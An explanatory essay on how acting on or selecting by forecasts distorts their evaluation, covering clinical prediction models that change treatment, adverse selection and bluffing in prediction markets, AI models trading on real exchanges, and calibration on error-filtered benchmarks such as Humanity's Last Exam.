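Using one model can also distort the data that another relies on. The death-prediction model's specificity fell by 8% to 15% when Vaid and colleagues built it after simulating the use of a kidney-injury model. When they introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. They found no updating method that worked in every case.

Retraining is dangerous in another way when a low predicted chance of survival leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After enough such cases, the retrained model gives similar patients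 a 0% chance. Even if the machines improve, the records won't show that these patients could now benefit.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In that example, the model's forecasts look accurate partly because they do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this can happen. It describes a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital decides to give the therapy only to the patients a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, so they lose the therapy, even though their tumors respond to it better.

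Doctors often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose that with radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months, but without it only 25% of the fast-growing group do. If the two groups are equally large, the new policy of withholding radiotherapy from the fast-growing group raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.68, while 15 more of every hundred patients in that group die within six months.

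A useful alarm can lower a model's AUC. If the first hospital also has a hundred patients with a 10% risk, who never set off the alarm, the AUC is 0.70 before anyone uses the model and 0.60 once the alarm has prevented 20 complications. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing which patients the hospital treated before it used the model and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

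They also prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and its use changes who gets treatment, it can remain calibrated only if the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care has changed. Each forecast has to match the frequency of the event both before and after the model is used, so that frequency can't have changed. A hospital that expects an unchanged model to stay perfectly calibrated is therefore more or less expecting its warnings not to help patients. The proof covers two types of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In a more varied group, benefits to some patients could cancel harm to others, and the model could stay calibrated even though the treatment made a difference.

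### Audits of working alarms

These results come from theory and simulation. Audits of real alarms show the problem less clearly, because nobody observes what would have happened without the alarms.

The most closely studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alarm used at hundreds of US hospitals. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), an audit of its first version found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment might help explain poor results like these, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. If the model had correctly flagged 80 of every 100 coming cases, staff would have had to prevent 70 of those 80 for the model to appear to miss two thirds of the remaining cases.

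Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined the second version in live use across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Here the alarms might have made the model look *better* than it was. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis if they had signs of organ failure and their doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a lab test for infection. An alarm can prompt those orders, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may count as a correct prediction.

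Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably when the new version arrived, and all four systems had already been using alarms from the old one. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area during which the second version ran silently. No clinical team saw its scores, so its alarms couldn't affect treatment or diagnosis. The AUC was 0.86, within the range from the live audit. This is mildly reassuring, but the hospitals were different, the live versions had been adjusted to local data, and the two teams measured organ failure differently.

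The silent figure has its own problem, a form of selection on outcomes. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the predictions hour by hour instead, the average AUC was only 0.62.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization. Calibration drifted in all four, often before the AUC changed, although nobody had altered the models. The drift was most strongly associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data. The study can't separate the effect of the systems' own warnings from these other changes.

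The more extra treatment an alarm brings, the more it distorts the record. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. Suppose, generously, that prompt antibiotics cut a patient's risk of death from 40% to 20%. The alarm would then lower the average risk from 28% to 26.4%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

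Other studies suggest larger effects, but on weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a before-and-after study in which deaths fell by 17% in relative terms, which would make a correct 40% forecast of death about 7 points too high. Another study found 18.7% fewer deaths among patients when staff confirmed their alarms within three hours. But staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and both factors affect survival independently of response time.

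### Which risk the number describes

In the antibiotics example, the same patients have three different risks: 40% without prompt treatment, 28% under usual care, and 26.4% under usual care with the alarm. A forecaster could truthfully report any of them. But if the forecaster reports "40%" without specifying which risk it is, nobody can judge the report, because nobody knows which outcomes would count against it.

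In the first hospital, 20 complications among a hundred treated patients support the claim "20% with treatment" but don't contradict "40% without treatment", which nobody has tested. Calling the model overconfident confuses the two claims. Retraining it on these results does too, because it uses the lower risk patients had with treatment as evidence that they don't need treatment.

Most models in use don't strictly estimate untreated risk either. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) points out that developers derive the predictions from data from before the model prompted any treatment. Doctors were already treating some of those patients on their own judgment, so the model predicts risk under the usual care of that time. The Epic scores, which run from 0 to 100, are even harder to interpret. Tuttle and colleagues note that they aren't absolute probabilities, so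 a score of 40 doesn't by itself mean a 40% risk.

An honest report therefore has to state what treatment it assumes, as in "40% without treatment, 20% with it". The alarm can depend on the first number or on the difference between the two. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs both numbers, while a manager planning how many beds to keep free needs the risk given the usual response.

### Finding the untreated risk

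The most direct method is to withhold the alarm for some randomly chosen patients, much as a counterfactual oracle hides some of its forecasts. Liley and colleagues propose using such a hold-out group for retraining too, since the score doesn't affect those patients' records.

To estimate the 40% risk with a standard error of 5 points, the first hospital has to withhold about 96 alarms. If nobody treats those patients, about 19 more of them will have the complication than if the alarms had sounded. In practice, doctors will notice and treat some of them anyway, which reduces the harm but means the hospital measures the risk under usual care instead of the untreated risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, add that withholding alarms becomes harder to defend once clinicians rely on them and they have become the standard of care.

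Hospitals can instead randomize whole wards or groups of caregivers, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Such a trial tests whether patients do better when staff have the model, which is arguably the more important question, but not whether a particular probability was right. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

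A less intrusive step is to record which patients received treatment because of a forecast. Vaid, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, urges health systems to start doing this promptly and warns of a "model-eat-model world" if they don't. Most other corrections require these records, but adding treatment to the model as another predictor can make matters worse. Suppose doctors treat severe cases, whose risk falls from 60% to 30%, and leave mild cases with a 20% risk untreated. Events then occur in 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, so if the data don't include severity, the model will estimate that treatment increases risk.

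Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate the effect of treatment separately and use it to reconstruct what would have happened without the alarm. For the patients whom the model flagged,

event rate without the alarm = observed event rate − (alarm's effect on the event rate among all patients) / (share of patients flagged).

Suppose the first hospital has 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Treatment lowers the risk of those 100 by 20 points, so the alarm changes the overall event rate by −2 points. Dividing this change by the flagged share of 0.1 gives −20 points, and subtracting that result from the observed 20% recovers the correct 40%.

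In the team's simulations, alarms that raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the model's observed sensitivity (the share of events it flagged) by about 40% and the share of alarms followed by an event by about 65%. The model had not changed, and the corrected figures were close to the true ones.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If treatment lowers the risk by 20 points but the hospital believes it lowers it by only 10, the formula gives an untreated risk of 30%, and a correct model still seems to overstate the risk by 10 points. A large randomized trial of the treatment would give a sound estimate. With ordinary records, analysts must assume they have measured everything that influences both who gets treated and who recovers, and the data can't confirm that assumption. The method also requires that the model affect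 care only through its alarms. It handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital stay, whereas the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

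## Odds offered to traders who may know more

The hospital's forecasts looked wrong because staff acted on them to change the outcome. Reporters who must bet at the odds they state, as bookmakers do, have a different problem, because other people decide which bets to accept. This problem arises even if nobody can affect the event.

Suppose a reporter posts 60% on events that happen 60% of the time. A share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and the reporter offers to buy or sell shares at 60 cents. The only traders who accept already know the outcome. If the event will happen, they buy, and the reporter collects 60 cents but pays out $1. If it won't, they sell, and the reporter pays 60 cents for a worthless share. The reporter loses money on every trade, with an average loss of 0.6 × $0.40 + 0.4 × $0.60 = $0.48 per share.

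The odds are calibrated over all questions. But the event always happens on questions where someone bought and never happens on questions where someone sold, because the traders are selecting on outcomes.

The loss on each trade is |r − y|, the distance between the posted probability r and the outcome y, which rewards exaggeration. If the event has a 60% chance of happening, a reporter who posts 60% loses 48 cents per share on average, while one who posts 100% loses only 40 cents.

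### Separate prices for buyers and sellers

Dealers deal with this problem, known as *adverse selection*, by quoting two prices. They sell at the higher one, the *ask*, and buy at the lower one, the *bid*. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a gap between the two would exist even if dealers had no costs and competition reduced their expected profit to zero. For a share in a yes-or-no event, their rule is

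ask = P(event | someone buys at the ask)

bid = P(event | someone sells at the bid).

Suppose a market maker thinks an event is 60% likely, 20% of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The next trader buys with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if the event is going to happen, and 0.4 if it isn't. The ask is the probability of the event given a buy, which is (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or about 69%. The same calculation for a sale gives a bid of 50%.

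| Traders who know the outcome | Bid | Ask | Average loss per share at a single price of 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 69% | 9.6 cents |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 24 cents |
| All | 0% | 100% | 48 cents |

With these quotes, the dealer doesn't regret a trade after making it. When someone buys at 69%, the dealer's probability rises to match that price. The dealer then quotes 60% and 77%.

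The gap narrows as trading reveals the answer. Each trade moves the dealer's probability up to the ask or down to the bid. These moves average zero, so their variances add, and the total can't exceed the variance of the outcome, which is 0.24 here. With 20% informed traders, the chance that the next trader buys stays between 40% and 60%, so each trade adds at least 0.24 times the squared gap to that total. The squared gaps therefore add up to at most 1 on average, so the average gap over 100 trades is at most about 10 percentage points. Glosten and Milgrom prove a general bound of this kind.

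Trading can also stop. If the uninformed traders in this example refuse to pay more than 65 cents, they won't buy at an ask of 69 cents. That leaves only informed buyers, so the dealer has to raise the ask to $1, where nobody can gain by buying. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a shutdown tends to last, because without trades the dealer never learns what the informed traders know.

A dealer who honestly believes an event has a 60% chance of happening can bid 50% and ask 69%. Each quote is a conditional forecast, like the hospital's "40% without treatment", so someone who reads the ask as the dealer's overall forecast will think the event more likely than the dealer does.

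### Paying traders for what they know

Someone who wants to learn what traders know may be willing to lose money to them, provided that the loss has a limit. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market maker for this purpose, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. As Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. The trader then receives the score of the new report and pays the score of the old one. Changing the probability of the eventual outcome from r to r′ earns

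b ln(r′ / r),

where b sets the size of the stakes.

In practice, traders buy shares from an automated market maker. If it has sold q₁ "yes" shares and q₂ "no" shares, it has collected C(q₁, q₂) − C(0, 0) in total, where

C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The current price of a "yes" share is e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)), so it rises smoothly as people buy.

Let b be $100 and the starting price be 50 cents. A trader who believes the probability is 60% buys 100 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 40.55 "yes" shares, which raises the price to 60 cents. The shares cost $22.31, or about 55 cents each. The trader makes $18.23 if the event happens and loses the $22.31 otherwise. The table compares this trade with a smaller and a larger one.

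| Price after the trade | Profit if yes | Profit if no | Expected profit for a trader who believes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | $9.53 | −$10.54 | $1.50 |
| 60 cents | $18.23 | −$22.31 | $2.01 |
| 70 cents | $33.65 | −$51.08 | −$0.24 |

Someone who trades once and wants the highest expected profit does best by trading truthfully. The trader pays the score of the previous report, which they can't change, and receives the score of their own. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a truthful report maximizes the score they expect to receive.

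Now suppose a second trader knows the answer is yes and buys until the price is almost $1. This trader makes 100 × ln(1/0.6) = $51.08. The two traders together gain $69.31, which is 100 × ln 2. The market maker can't lose more than that however many people trade, whereas the reporter who kept offering shares at 60 cents had no limit on losses. The market maker's loss is limited because each trader pays the previous trader's score, so only the scores of the first and last reports affect the total.

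### When a false bet pays

A trader who can come back later may profit from misleading the others first. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with two coins. Alice and Bob each privately see one fair coin toss, then trade in a market on whether both coins landed heads. The price starts at 25 cents. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. For simplicity, Alice's first trade must be either truthful or the one she would make if her coin had landed heads.

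Suppose Alice's coin landed tails, so she knows the answer is no. With b at $100, she can truthfully move the price to zero and make $28.77. She can also bluff:

1. She raises the price to 50 cents, as if she had heads. This will cost her $40.55.
2. If Bob has tails, he moves the price to zero, and Alice has nothing left to gain.
3. If Bob has heads, he allows for a possible bluff and raises the price to 75 cents. Alice then moves it to zero and makes $138.63.

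Bob has heads half the time, so the bluff earns −40.55 + 138.63/2 = $28.77 on average, the same as telling the truth. The payoffs are equal because Bob expects Alice to bluff one third of the time when she has tails. If he always trusted her, he would raise the price to $1, and her profit from correcting it would be unlimited. Always telling the truth is therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own.

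The final price is always right, but the price after Alice's first trade can mislead. When she moves it to 50 cents, both coins are heads only 37.5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that bluffing depends on how the traders' information is related. In one of their examples, customers bet on whether a factory used good materials, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke. If we already knew the quality of the materials, learning whether one customer's product broke wouldn't help us predict whether another's did. In such cases truth-telling is an equilibrium, and it is the only one if every possible observation is informative and leads to a different belief.

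The coins are different because they are independent and jointly determine the answer, as votes determine an election. Chen and colleagues prove that with such independent information, truth-telling is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once, provided each trader's information matters whatever the others know. If there is no fixed last trade, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

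When traders want to trade depends on whether going first is more profitable. Suppose two witnesses are each right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no fact, and the price starts at 50 cents. If both trade truthfully, the first expects to make $19.27 and the second only $12.65, because much of what the second knows is already in the price. In the coin game, the first truthful trader expects to make $21.58 and the second $34.66, because each coin is more valuable to someone who also knows the other. The witnesses want to trade at once, while Alice wants to keep her coin secret until Bob has revealed his.

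Economists call the witnesses' information *substitutes* and the coins *complements*. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) extends the result for substitutes beyond the factory example. If the traders' information satisfies a strict form of substitution, then in every equilibrium each trader reports truthfully before the next trader's first chance to trade.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues also propose shrinking the gains and losses from later trades. If Alice's second trade counts only half as much, she bluffs 1 time in 15 when she has tails, instead of 1 time in 3. They prove that, with two traders who have independent information, the price then approaches the right value exponentially fast in every equilibrium. But someone who learns something new late in the market has less reason to reveal it.

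### AI models that trade

Most of the evidence on AI traders comes from exchanges where people trade with each other. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. From February 9, the models could also trade with real money on Polymarket. A win here means a profit on a position held until the event was decided.

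| Model | Wins on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Wins on Polymarket | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −16.0% | 10.5% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 51.9% | −20.0% | 71.4% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −20.5% | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −25.9% | 33.3% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −30.5% | 14.3% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −30.8% | No trades | 0% |

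Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate first predictions were the main reason some models did better than others. But the model with the smallest loss on Kalshi won less than a third of its settled positions, and on Polymarket the model with the most wins had the second-worst return. A high win rate isn't enough to make a profit, because a share bought at 80 cents has to win 80% of the time to break even, while one bought at 10 cents needs to win only 10% of the time.

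The study didn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether the models' probabilities were wrong. Trading costs explain part of the losses. The gap between bid and ask was often 2 to 5 cents, and a model that bought at 50 cents and could sell only at 48 had lost 4% of its stake without a forecasting error. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early. On Kalshi, at least 71% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, so the results are weak evidence about other subjects.

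These models accepted other people's prices, which is safer than posting their own. Suppose a calibrated model gives 60% on each of a hundred questions, but market prices reflect more information. Half of the questions trade at 80 cents and half at 40 cents, and both prices are right. The model sells the first group and buys the second. Because every trade is at a fair price, the model loses only the trading costs, even though its Brier score is worse than the market's (0.24 against 0.20). The reporter who let informed traders choose lost 48 cents per share.

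Results from newer models are consistent with this but don't prove it. *ForecastGym* (2026) simulated trades based on forecasts that four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, made without seeing the market price. Holding each position until the event was decided lost about 4 to 6 cents per dollar, but the margins of error ran from losses of nearly 30 cents to gains of about 20. Selling at the benchmark's next time step lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, and for three of the four models the loss was too large to attribute to chance.

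### Accuracy and profit

A more accurate forecaster can earn less. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 45% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.2625, compared with 0.33 for one who says 90%. But the first sells and loses 10 cents per share on average, while the second buys and makes 10 cents. The profit per share depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Yang, Mahns and colleagues grade AI models on 1,367 real events by Brier score, calibration and market return, because they think no single measure fully captures a forecast's quality.

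Accuracy and profit would agree if the payment were the improvement in the score. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) grades AI forecasters by what it calls Alpha, the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's:

Alpha = average of [(m − y)² − (r − y)²],

where m is the market price. This is exactly what Hanson's method would pay someone for moving the price from m to r, with the Brier score in place of the logarithmic one.

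Measuring Alpha reliably takes many questions because good markets leave little room for improvement. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates the likely advantage over a well-calibrated market at 0.01 to 0.03. A forecaster who correctly says 60% whenever the market says 50% has an expected Alpha of 0.01, but luck moves the result on a single question by about 0.1 in either direction. It takes nearly 400 independent questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. The Alpha benchmark's set of Polymarket questions has 126.

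Large profits can rest on even less evidence. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that someone who believed Polymarket's prices and traded against Kalshi's would have made 73 cents per dollar on the 2024 US presidential contest at the national level. The same strategy would have lost money in that year's races for governor, where the opposite one would have made 23 cents. All the national trades depended on one election, so the 73 cents is a single observation.

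### What a trade reveals about belief

If a share costs 50 cents, a trader who puts the probability at 60% and one who puts it at 90% will both buy it. The size of the trade might distinguish them, but it also depends on how much risk they accept. In the logarithmic market with b at $100, a trader who has $100 in total, puts the probability at 60%, and values every doubling of wealth equally will stop buying when the price reaches about 55 cents. The price then understates the trader's belief, even though the trade is sincere.

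An AI model's trading results also depend on the rules for turning its forecasts into trades. Zhang and colleagues allowed no model to put more than 15% of its account into one market. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed past markets with the same forecaster throughout, changing only the rules for choosing trades, sizing them and limiting risk. These changes materially improved the results, although the sample was modest.

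A trader's profit also depends on its rivals' mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten honest AI traders in a logarithmic market and found that they tended to be right or wrong together. A mediocre forecaster who made different mistakes could do well against them.

Steady profits after costs, over many unrelated events, are good evidence that a trader knows something the price doesn't reflect or has found a weakness in the exchange's rules, but they are poor evidence of honesty, since Alice's bluffs are profitable too. Losses are equally poor evidence of dishonesty or miscalibration, because the reporter who lost 48 cents per share had the right probability but should have set a wider gap between bid and ask, or made no offer.

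A better test of honesty is to record the forecast separately from the trade and score it on every question, including questions nobody traded on. It also matters whether the forecaster had seen the price. When *ForecastGym* showed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price, the gap between the model's forecasts and the price shrank by about half. Such a change can be honest, because a price is evidence of what other people know.

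## Benchmarks and red-team loops built from a model's mistakes

Strong models soon get nearly everything right on ordinary tests, so people who build hard tests pick out the questions that models answer wrongly, much as informed traders pick out the odds that are wrong. But a test made of past mistakes chooses questions by how models answered them, so it can make even a calibrated model look extremely overconfident.

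### Keeping only the errors

Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions, reports 90% confidence on each, and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated. A test designer then keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong. If model A gives the same answers with the same confidence, it gets none right. Its calibration error rises from 0 to 90 percentage points and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.81, although the model hasn't changed.

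The designer then gives the same 100 questions to model B, which was also right on 900 of the original 1,000 at 90% confidence. Model B's score on them depends on how many of its errors it shares with model A.

| Errors that B shares with A | B's accuracy on the 100 questions | B's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 60% | 30 points |
| 100 | 0% | 90 points |

If the two models made mistakes independently, they would share about 10 errors, and model B would still look calibrated. With 40 shared errors, model B looks overconfident by 30 points, even though it had no part in choosing the questions.

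All this assumes that the models repeat their mistakes. If model A instead had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every new try, it would get about 90 of the 100 questions right the second time, and the gap would disappear.

### How models filtered Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Contributors first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short exact answer went on to human review only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go on even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these conditions. Human reviewers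 then chose the final set.

In the exam, each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The organizers report a root-mean-square calibration error. They square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, average the squares and take the root, so large gaps count for more than in the usual formula. At launch in 2025, they found calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%.

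The table shows results for the finished exam. Its last column gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed to be certain, which is 100 minus the accuracy.

| Model | Helped filter the questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
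| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, late 2026 | No | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, late 2026 | No | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of the exam's contributors published in 2026. The last two rows are from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The model names for the two rows above them are from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models, but no calibration error.

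Calibration errors have fallen a great deal since 2025, partly because higher accuracy automatically reduces them. The first-place model is only 6 points better than one that always claims certainty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is only 3 points better, but the second-place model is 34 points better.

### How much of the error filtering could explain

The models that filtered the questions got only 3% to 8% right on the finished exam, so their mistakes were mostly stable. The arithmetic for model A roughly applies to them.

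The number of attempts limits how large the effect could be. If a filtering model is perfectly calibrated over all 70,000 attempts, it gives about c/(1 − c) correct answers for every error at confidence c, so each error accounts for about 1/(1 − c) attempts. The model answered all 13,000 surviving questions wrongly. If its average confidence on them were above 81%, calibration would require more than 70,000 attempts. A model would reach this limit if it reported 81% confidence on every attempt and failed only on the surviving questions.

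Filtering alone could therefore give a calibrated model an error of about 81 points, close to the 83 to 89 points that the filtering models showed. But this is an extreme case, in which the model gets 81% of the experts' attempts right and all the filtering models fail on the same questions. If a model was right on 40% of the attempts, and said 40% each time, filtering would give it an error of only 40 points. The 70,000 attempts also include revised versions of the same questions, because contributors could revise a question and try again. To measure how much of the error came from filtering, we would need the models' confidence on the 57,000 attempts that failed to get past them.

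Later models were not used in the filtering, so their errors are even harder to interpret. Suppose two models both report 75% for every question and have the following accuracy.

| | Questions that survived | Attempts that didn't | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 25% | 86% | 75% |
| Overconfident model | 25% | 50% | 45% |

Both models would get 25% of the exam right with a calibration error of 50 points, almost exactly GPT-5's result. The first merely shares many of the older models' mistakes, while the second is overconfident in general. Their exam scores don't show this difference, but a test on unfiltered questions could.

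Comparisons between later models are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-place model answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy, but Gemini's calibration error was 51 and the other model's was 20. Filtering can't fully explain Gemini's error, since the other model avoided most of it.

A low calibration error doesn't prove good calibration either, because a test made of mistakes rewards underconfidence. At current accuracy, a model that says 45% for every question would look almost calibrated on this exam, even if it was right 90% of the time elsewhere. Developers can also study the public questions before they train a new model, so the consortium lists models released after the exam separately.

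If a model can tell from a question's style that it comes from an unusually hard test, its honest confidence should be lower, just as a forecaster should consider why someone asked about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. When a benchmark selects questions the model got wrong, high confidence is excusable only to the extent that the model couldn't have anticipated the difficulty.

### Wrong answer keys

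A filter that keeps the questions models get wrong also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and the filtering models fail on 20% of the others. Of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps nearly all 50 with wrong keys and 190 with correct ones. This raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

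Human review removes some of these questions, but the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. Phan and colleagues later had experts audit samples of the exam and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't count toward a model's score. On the text-only questions, the repairs lowered the calibration errors of seven models by 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2's fell from 45 to 36. On the questions where the wording or the answer key had changed, its accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

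Known mistakes in the exam thus account for about a fifth of GPT-5.2's original error, and the uncertain questions may contain more. But the repairs could also make the models look somewhat better than they are. Human experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues ran several models on each question and used disagreements with the answer key as one sign of a problem. They were therefore more likely to notice a wrong answer in the key if it counted against the models than if the models happened to give the same answer.

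In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an edition of Humanity's Last Exam that it keeps correcting. The organizers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means that recent models answered them correctly, the exam's questions are now filtered against those models too.

### Unstable rankings and contested labels

A filtered test might still rank models usefully even if nobody trusts its absolute scores. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using each of 18 language models as the filter. For each filter, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the examples, removed the examples that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process.

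In MNLI, one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the set filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

The ranking changed with the choice of filter. A model typically dropped several places when it was the filter, except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Some of this instability was inevitable, because close scores can change order by chance. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and not using the filtering model to judge how hard the test is.

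Phang and colleagues also looked at how much people agreed on the answers. In two of the datasets, five people had labeled each example, and the majority label became the official answer. The stronger the filtering model, the less people had agreed on the examples that remained. Those examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and asking models to predict how people's judgments divide.

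The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to today's much larger models. But Humanity's Last Exam compares models in the same way, and its filter included models from only three companies.

### Easy questions that models failed

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a much weaker filter in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests how reliably models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds.

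The team gave each new question to five models, four times each, and kept it if any of the 20 answers was wrong. If every answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, this filter would keep 64% of the questions. The team then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong at least once. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, this figure was 92.4%, compared with 97.8% for single answers. If its mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been only about 70%. It was higher because the mistakes were concentrated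 on a few questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together accounted for 11. Shared errors like these allow a filter based on older models to lower the scores of newer ones.

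The team also filtered the families by human results, keeping one only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. People answered 80.3% of the original questions correctly before this step and later quality checks, and 90.8% of the original questions in the final test. Part of that rise comes from keeping questions on which people happened to do well, so the final test somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and models.

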